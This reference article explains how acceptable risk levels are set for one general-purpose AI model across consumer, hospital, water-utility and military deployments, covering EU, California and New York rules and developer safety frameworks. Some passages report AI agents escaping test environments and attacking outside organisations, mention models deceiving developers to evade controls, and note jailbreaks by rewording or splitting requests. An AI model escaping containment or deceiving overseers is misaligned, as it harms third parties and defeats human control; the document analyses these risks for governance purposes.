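# Setting different acceptable risk levels for one general-purpose AI model across its deployments

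## Why one model needs several acceptable risk levels

A general-purpose AI model is a trained neural network that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing code and explaining blood tests. A company trains the model once, at great expense, and then sells it or builds on it many times. The same network may run in a phone app and in a tool used by a hospital or an army. People accept different amounts of risk in these settings, because a bad film recommendation wastes an evening while a wrong reading of a patient's symptoms can kill. Setting acceptable risk levels for a general-purpose model means deciding how much harm each use may cause, then finding out whether one shared network, with different arrangements around it, can stay within all of those limits.

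### Model, system and deployment

A model, in the strict sense, is the neural network before anyone builds a product on it. It consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how strongly the network's nodes affect one another. A system is a product built on a model, with its own instructions, filters, tools and user interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

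A deployment context is defined by who uses the system, for what task, under what supervision, and what an error can do there. One system can have many deployment contexts. If a teenager asks a chat assistant for help with homework and a nurse asks the same assistant whether two drugs interact, those are separate contexts, even if the assistant's maker never anticipated the nurse's use. The company that trains the model is its developer. An organisation that uses a system in its own work, such as a hospital or a water utility, is a deployer. Often a third firm turns the developer's model into the product that the deployer uses.

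### Why product safety starts from a use

How strong a rope should be depends on whether it will tie a parcel or hold a climber. Product safety has long followed this principle. Whether a product is safe enough depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states in its documents and marketing.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, describes the usual procedure for assessing risk. The assessor first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The assessor next identifies the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the maker reduces it and the assessor checks it again. Foreseeable misuse includes ordinary human behaviour, such as that of children or of people who skip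 the manual. Under the guide, designers should plan for this behaviour even though suppliers may consider it the customer's mistake.

General-purpose models fit this procedure badly. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that such models have either no intended purpose or a very broad one. OpenAI built GPT-4 to predict the next word of a text, and people then used it for almost anything. An assessor can test a system that gives advice on a few named clinical conditions against that use, but the same system has to meet other requirements if it conducts job interviews. Without a particular use to assess, people tend to discuss generic risks such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, and much of the work of assessing specific risks falls to whoever builds the product.

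European regulators found older medical AI easier to assess. Pouget and Zuhdi count 240 AI-based devices, over half of them for radiology, that carried the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules, between 2015 and March 2020, though no standard yet covered AI in medicine. Most did one narrow job and were trained on a closed, well-defined dataset, so regulators felt able to judge them.

### Harm, risk and the level that somebody accepts

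ISO/IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition is a little narrow for AI, because a system that screens job applicants unfairly harms them without physically injuring anyone. Pouget and Zuhdi note that EU law on AI also requires makers to consider privacy and discrimination.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and what chance people have to avoid or limit the damage. The last factor matters a great deal for AI, because a wrong answer harms no one if a competent person catches it in time. Two deployments with the same rate of wrong answers can therefore carry very different risks. Manufacturers often plot likelihood against severity in a small grid, three by three or five by five, and company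 policy specifies which squares are acceptable.

Some risk always remains after every protective measure. Engineers call this residual risk, and they call a product "safe" if its residual risk is tolerable, which is a weaker guarantee than most buyers assume. An acceptable risk level is the amount of expected harm that a responsible body has agreed to tolerate in a given deployment. ISO/IEC use "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. They say that the level depends on the context and on society's current values, and that people should review it when better protection becomes affordable.

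A single deployment may need more than one acceptable risk level because it can make more than one kind of error. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires. It must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest. It must also raise false alarms no more often than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month, because crews sent to false alarms are unavailable for real fires. The false-alarm limit comes from the existing service's record, so it could not have been found by studying the neural network alone.

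### Who may set the level

Tests can measure how often a system fails. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement, and different bodies make it in different deployments.

A regulator can set an acceptable risk level, or at least a goal, for a whole class of products. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the safety case in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The idea, as Habli and colleagues describe it, was that regulators should set the goals and that developers and operators, who know the technology better, should choose how to meet them. An AI model's developer can decide what to release and to whom, but it seldom knows enough about a particular hospital ward or pumping station to judge the risk there. The deployer does, and can insist on a stricter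 level than the law requires.

Pouget and Zuhdi report that Europe's standards bodies did not want to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission could set a separate threshold for each use. For example, a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups might trigger an investigation of a system that evaluates job performance, while a much smaller gap might trigger one for a system that decides who gets medical care.

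*ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015) described how, in the US Department of Defense, rank determined who could accept a risk from equipment. A programme manager could accept a low or medium risk, but only the head of acquisition for that service could accept a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the units that would use the equipment also had to agree, because its operators and maintainers were the people who could be hurt. Commanders in the field could accept operational risks, which come from the mission itself, without asking acquisition officials.

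The requirement that users agree has no obvious counterpart in a consumer app. Nobody represents the app's users before release, which is one reason regulators take an interest.

### One model in four places

Four organisations use the same hypothetical model, each in a way that developers and their customers now discuss or attempt.

| Deployment | People at risk | Who checks the output | What an error can do |
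|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | Millions of users, some of them children or unwell | Usually only the user | Mostly small losses; now and then, dangerous advice about health |
| Hospital triage assistant | Patients in the waiting room | A triage nurse, often in a hurry | An urgent patient waits too long, or a mild case takes a bed |
| Adviser to water-plant operators | Every household on the network, and plant staff | The operator on shift, backed by alarms and separate protective devices | The operator sets a wrong chemical dose or overlooks a fault |
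| Military intelligence summariser | Soldiers, and civilians near a possible target | An analyst, then a commander | A false or missing detail enters a decision to attack or to hold back |

Suppose training has left this model with one fault. When a long file gives two values for the same quantity, the model sometimes reports the older one. In the chat app, a user reads last year's tax threshold and pays a small penalty. In the hospital, the summary shows a blood pressure from the morning instead of the one from ten minutes ago, and a patient who is getting worse looks stable. At the water plant, the model suggests a chlorine dose for yesterday's flow, and an operator who glances at the gauge will catch it. The intelligence summary places a column of vehicles where it was six hours earlier, and an analyst who sees only the summary has nothing to check it against.

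The chat app's typical mistake does little harm, but the app probably shouldn't have the laxest risk level of the four deployments, because it has the weakest check on mistakes and the widest public. ISO/IEC observe that employers can control risk through training, procedures and equipment that workers must use, and that homes usually offer none of this. An error that occurs once in a million conversations will also occur regularly in an app with millions of users.

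Human checks also vary in quality. Habli and colleagues warn that oversight suffers in organisations where staff do not feel safe to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report* describes early evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A tired nurse who approves forty recommendations in a row may not be an effective safeguard, despite formally counting as one.

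### What the four share and what can differ

All four deployments run on the same weights, so they share the same faults from training and the same weaknesses to misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A trick that works in the chat app may well work on the hospital's version. Changes to the model can also spread across deployments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications depend on models that a third party maintains and may update without notice. The model behind a utility's adviser could therefore change soon after the utility tests it.

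Each organisation that deploys the model can write its own instructions for it, filter its inputs and outputs, and decide who gets access. It can also choose whether to connect the model to tools, and it can put a person or a separate device between the model's output and its effects on the world. Any of these measures that lowers risk is a safeguard.

Developers already sell one set of weights under different safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic tuned these safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some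 areas. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for the less restricted form.

Those safeguards address misuse. They would not stop a model from reporting an old blood pressure, because the request is innocent and the answer looks normal. That error needs a different measure, such as a direct link to the bedside monitor or a rule that the summary must show the time of every reading. In most cases the fault stays in the model's weights, and the deployer limits the harm it can cause.

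The shared and adjustable parts can also overlap. If the hospital trains the model further on its own records, it changes the weights, and test results for the original model no longer exactly describe the one the nurses are using.

### Whether shared evidence can support four claims

A developer's tests of a model are expensive, and few deployers could repeat them, so each of the four organisations would like to rely on them. But each has to defend a different claim: that the model is acceptable for the public at large, for patients in a queue, for a town's water, or for decisions about the use of force. Can evidence about the model they share support all four claims?

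In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that questions about a model's safety usually can't be answered without specifying the context. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, and the model that writes the text has no access to the malicious part. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

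Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* presents both sides without settling the dispute, though it finds many of the objections to model-level control compelling.

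For these four deployments, O'Keefe's position seems closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and say that their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice, and most of the errors in the table are of this kind. Habli and colleagues want to combine the two sorts of evidence by using an argument about the model to support an argument about the system, which must also deal with the setting and the people in it.

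A fault found in testing is probably more informative across deployments than a clean result. If testers find that a model confuses old values with new ones, all four organisations have a reason to look for the same fault in their own files. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. For example, a model can pass a medical licensing exam without being tested on a patient file that contains two blood pressure readings. In February 2026 the report concluded that current techniques could lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

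## Limits that apply to the model in every deployment

A hospital can decide how many triage errors to tolerate because the errors happen on its own wards and its nurses can catch some of them. Other harms spread beyond the deployment and may hurt people who have never used the model. No hospital or utility can accept that risk on their behalf, so somebody has to set one limit that applies to the model wherever it is deployed.

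### Risks that no single deployment can contain

Help with mass-casualty weapons is the clearest case for a limit that applies in every deployment. Someone who wants a model's help to make a nerve agent will try every version they can reach and use the one with the weakest safeguards. Strict safeguards in three deployments, including the hospital's, therefore give little protection if the fourth is lax.

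Someone who steals the weights can run the model without most of its safeguards, because filters, access rules and human review are separate from the weights. The stolen copy retains the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone legal access to what a thief would otherwise have to steal. It cannot recall the copies or change the instructions other people give the model. The decision to publish therefore applies to every later use, including uses for which the developer would never have sold the model.

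A model can also cause harm before any customer deploys it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) escaped test environments at two developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. None of the victims had deployed the agents, so no deployer could have set an acceptable risk level for them.

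The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used (Euronews, cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the replies.

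The EU's AI Act exempts research, which creates a legal difficulty. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If it doesn't, a developer's own laboratory would be the only place where a powerful model could harm outsiders without breaching the Act's rules on models.

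### European duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as some in medicine, and for general-purpose models. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

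A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. It may also use other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. Four risks are always on the list that a signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
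- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each of these, the developer defines tiers of risk by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a tier might begin where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. The developer must add a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities, models can improve after the assessment, and people can get round safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it.

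"Model" has an unusually wide meaning here. It generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, the widely used ones and those with few or no safeguards. A developer therefore can't pass by presenting only the safeguarded version in its consumer app. It must also take account of the software and computing power that customers will foreseeably add, so the assessment still depends partly on deployments even though the limit applies to the model.

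The chapter treats theft of model weights similarly. At a minimum, signatories must plan for insiders, including AI models, and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The listed precautions include sandboxes, sealed environments meant to stop a model from copying itself out. The duty to protect the weights ends once the developer publishes or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model weaker than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

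The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk to each developer, which chooses its own criteria and may estimate a risk as loosely as "moderate" or "critical". The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, receives the developer's justification and can question it. Whether that is enough depends on how precise developers are willing to be.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

American states have relied more on requiring developers to publish how they manage risk. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must cover their capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using the model internally. They must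 also send the state summaries of any assessments of that internal use, by default every three months.

Unlike the Code, the statute specifies how large the harm must be. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as using it, but excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It does not specify how unlikely such an incident must be.

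Developers have to report a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count as one. On a plain reading, developers might not have to report an agent that escaped and broke into another company without deceiving them or hurting anyone. Under the EU's Code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model.

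New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An amendment signed in March 2026 adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above that threshold.

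### What developers have committed themselves to

Both states enforce what developers write, so the content of the frameworks matters. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined the twelve frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

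| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best practice on every criterion combined | 51% | 28% |

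The last row shows a hypothetical company that matches the best of its rivals on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, where firms can adopt board committees and audits from banking. It would score only 28% on risk analysis, which suggests that no company in the industry has a good method yet.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the part of risk analysis that covers the maximum risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for loss of control. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state what probability of it would be acceptable. No company combined severity with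 probability, documented how it arrived at its tolerance, or set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

Several frameworks also judged risk by comparison with competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Google DeepMind added a similar allowance when it revised its framework. This has some logic, since a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But if every developer measures itself against the others, one company's lapse can loosen the limit for all of them, and the total risk can grow while each company truthfully reports a small increase.

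Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company could score well with thresholds set far too high, and a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The new policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained the change at length. The finding on risk tolerance seems the most reliable, because readers can check whether a document contains a probability.

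### Regulating uses or regulating models

Some critics think rules attached to models are a mistake. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law governs how computers are built, yet a person who commits a crime with one is liable. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. The argument in a Fortune article (2026) is probably better. To certify a model in advance, a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead.

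That argument works well against a general certificate of safety. It works less well against a short list of catastrophes, because a tester can check whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen without knowing whether a bank or a school will buy the model. Liability is also a poor remedy for an attack that kills thousands, especially if the attacker has no money or is dead.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that if a model tends to deceive, that tendency is likely to have arisen in training. Users can seldom detect it and may be its victims. Rules on use can also burden far more people than rules on a few developers. They argue that under a bill Texas considered until March 2025, a company that used a language model to help draft a job advertisement might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment.

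Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticise rules triggered by a model's properties. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when given more computing time for each question, and a much smaller version that beat many leading models at coding. The smaller model would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in an earlier California bill. Developers could avoid rules triggered by dangerous behaviour by not looking for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company, for example any that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Its duties could then cover stolen research secrets, sabotage by staff and several models working together, none of which a test of one model would reveal.

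SB 53 already does part of this. It combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold, counts later training towards the computing total, and requires a state department to review the definitions every year. Neither version replaces rules on how models are used. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues for keeping frontier laws and deployment laws separate, with cross-references where they overlap. That division fits the evidence best, because a regulator of models can't judge a hospital's triage queue, and a hospital can't check whether its supplier's model weights are protected from theft.

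### The order in which to set the limits

The model-wide limit has to come first, and each deployment can then have its own level within it. Suppose a developer has chosen a limit *L* for the yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Let *R*₀ be the risk from developing, testing and storing the model, and *R*₁ to *R*₄ the risk that each of four deployments adds. For small probabilities, the condition is roughly:

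*R*₀ + *R*₁ + *R*₂ + *R*₃ + *R*₄ ≤ *L*

If *R*₀ alone exceeds *L*, no deployer can fix this with better filters or more attentive staff. Four deployments can also exceed *L* together even when the risk from each looks negligible. Because nobody can yet measure these terms very precisely, the Code uses capability tiers and a safety margin.

The hospital's tolerance for triage errors is separate from the shared limit, *L*, and the hospital may make it as strict as it likes. But it can't use up more of *L* without the developer's agreement. If its doctors want fewer restrictions on questions about poisons so that they can treat patients faster, the developer has to count the chance that someone steals a doctor's login. If the total risk then exceeds *L*, even if the hospital is well run, the developer must refuse the request or tighten restrictions elsewhere.

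## Finding the legal risk class of each deployment

Within the model-wide limit, a hospital or utility can set its own level of tolerable harm, but in the European Union the AI Act first determines its legal duties. The Act sorts uses of AI into risk classes, each with its own duties. These classes apply to systems rather than to the models inside them, so one model can run in products of every class at once.

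### The four classes

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk uses are lawful but carry heavy requirements, such as risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight. A third class has mainly transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems that talk to the public have these duties as well. The fourth class, which includes most AI, poses little or no risk and has hardly any duties.

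Most of the bans concern something a person builds or does deliberately, but the newest can also depend on safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans systems that generate sexual images of children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers a general-purpose image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The amendment mentions refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The ban can therefore cover one app but not another built on the same model, because only the second has a filter that works.

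### Two routes to the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act contains the rules for the high-risk class, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording. Article 6(1) deals with products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices, lifts, toys and cars. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product also needs an assessment by an independent body before sale.

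Article 6(2) deals with uses that the Act names directly. Annex III lists them under eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Under each heading, only the listed uses count as high-risk. Software that marks exams is high-risk, for example, but timetabling software isn't high-risk just because a school uses it. The list is complete until the Commission amends it.

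In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Some product laws let a manufacturer carry out its own assessment if it follows official standards. According to the draft, choosing that procedure doesn't take the product out of the high-risk class.

### When a listed use escapes the class

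Some systems in Annex III do little more than clerical work. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider take a listed use out of the high-risk class if the system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. One of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
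- It looks for deviations from past patterns in completed decisions, and nobody changes a decision without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply.

The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. A system that files visa documents into fixed folders may qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" may not, because the label is already a judgement about the case. A system that recommends what to do in a particular case doesn't qualify as preparation either. The provider decides for itself whether a condition holds, and nobody separately assesses how dangerous the system is. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, and must register the system in an EU database.

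A provider can't avoid the class just by requiring a person to approve each output, because human involvement matters only as evidence of what task the system performs. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules doesn't help either, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. This affects many products built on general-purpose models, which often retrieve a file, summarise it and then suggest an action. The retrieval step might qualify for the exception by itself, but the whole product would not.

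The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, work performance or likely behaviour. A system that profiles people is already assessing them, so its provider can hardly claim that it only prepares for an assessment. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment tool looks for departures from past hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might otherwise meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A customs tool that scores shipments by their contents and route isn't profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

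### Products sold for any purpose

The Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's own documents and marketing, as product safety law generally does. But a general-purpose chat assistant can mark exams even if its provider has never mentioned exams. Read literally, the Act would let a provider keep such a system out of the high-risk class by describing its purpose vaguely.

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines is meant to prevent this. Under the European Commission's reading, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable must limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise the system's intended purpose includes those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of a high-risk use and people are reasonably likely to try it. Excluding a use in the terms of service doesn't help if the provider's examples or marketing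 promote it. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

Suppose an assistant's terms forbid its use in hiring, but the provider's website features a recruiter who ranks applicants with it. The draft would treat that assistant as high-risk. If the website, sales presentations and technical documents all excluded hiring, the provider would have a good case that hiring does not make the assistant high-risk. A company that ignored the exclusion and built a hiring tool on the assistant could then become responsible for the provider's duties.

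The rule about contradictory marketing has a firm legal basis, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional material. The rule about silence is easier to challenge. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability as a reason to include a use in it. A provider could make this argument in court, since the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But without paragraph 12, a company that advertises an assistant for everything would avoid almost all of the regulatory burden that falls on a company openly selling a tool for marking exams.

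The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version yet. It invited comments on a draft until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help desk for the Act. The draft predates the July amendment and quotes the old definition of a safety component, so at least that part needs revision.

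### Later dates and a narrower definition

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendment did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models. Most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

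The delay came partly from missing technical standards, which are meant to explain how providers can comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

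Systems that reach the market before the new dates will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Later units of the same type are also exempt if at least one unit was sold in time and the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment's explanation of this exemption doesn't mention replacing the model inside a product. Many providers will have a reason to argue that a new model leaves the design unchanged, though they would probably struggle to make that case.

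The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which matters for both regulated products and critical infrastructure. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Since July, a component fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such risks. Under the amended Article 6, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control don't qualify.

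But the change is smaller than it first appears, because Article 6 also keeps any system in the category if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving fuel isn't a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion. A system that schedules the heating around a family's habits isn't one, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill. So even if a provider avoids having a safety function by describing its product differently, the system stays in the category if its failure would be dangerous.

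### Classifying the four deployments

The four deployments from the start of this reference can go through the same sequence of checks: whether the Act applies, whether it bans the use, whether the system is part of a regulated product, whether Annex III lists the use, and whether Article 6(3) exempts it.

| Deployment | Likely EU class | What could change the answer | Start of high-risk duties |
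|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | Transparency duties | Marketing for listed uses, or for every purpose without consistent limits | 2 December 2027, if high-risk |
| Hospital triage assistant | High-risk, probably by both routes | A redesign that leaves only clerical work | 2 December 2027 as a listed use; 2 August 2028 as a medical device |
| Adviser to water-plant operators | Unsettled | Whether it counts as a safety component, and whether the state has designated the utility as critical | 2 December 2027, if high-risk |
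| Military intelligence summariser | Outside the Act | Any civilian or police use | None while its use is exclusively military |

The consumer chat app isn't banned if it doesn't manipulate its users or exploit children in ways likely to cause significant harm. It isn't a regulated product unless the provider gives it a medical or similar purpose. Its risk class therefore depends on Annex III, and largely on how the provider markets it. If the provider advertises one assistant "for every task" and shows teachers marking essays with it, the app is high-risk under paragraph 12. The same software would probably be subject only to transparency duties if the provider sold it for personal writing and everyday questions and excluded the Annex III uses everywhere.

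Even with such exclusions, a nurse may ask the app whether two drugs interact, and a wrong answer could hurt a patient as badly as one from a hospital system. The nurse's question doesn't change the app's risk class, which depends on the provider's intended purpose.

The **hospital triage assistant** is probably high-risk by two routes. Annex III covers emergency patient triage, under the same point as the handling of emergency calls. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is also usually a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. The Article 6(3) exception applies only to the Annex III route, and it is unavailable here because estimating how urgently someone needs care evaluates that person's health, which is profiling. When both routes apply, the amendment gives precedence to the assessment procedure in device law, so the provider follows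 that procedure.

The hospital could buy a simpler tool, such as one that turns a nurse's dictation into structured fields. Turning free text into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task, so this tool might not be classed as high-risk. The model's problem with outdated values could still affect it. If the tool enters the morning's blood pressure as the current one, the triage nurse sees the same wrong number that the high-risk assistant would have shown.

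For an AI adviser to water-plant operators, the relevant part of Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water. The European Commission's draft limits this to AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and excludes tools that only inform operators or optimise the plant. Under the draft, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, and so is a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

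A system that suggests chlorine doses is harder to classify. The European Commission's examples for electricity include a system that warns grid operators of a coming outage. It isn't high-risk because it only gives operators more options, doesn't act by itself and is one precaution among several. The chlorine system looks similar if an operator can reject its suggestions and separate devices guard against a dangerous dose. But under the July amendment, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a badly wrong chlorine dose can do that. The final guidelines will need to clarify how the amended text applies to advice that an operator may ignore.

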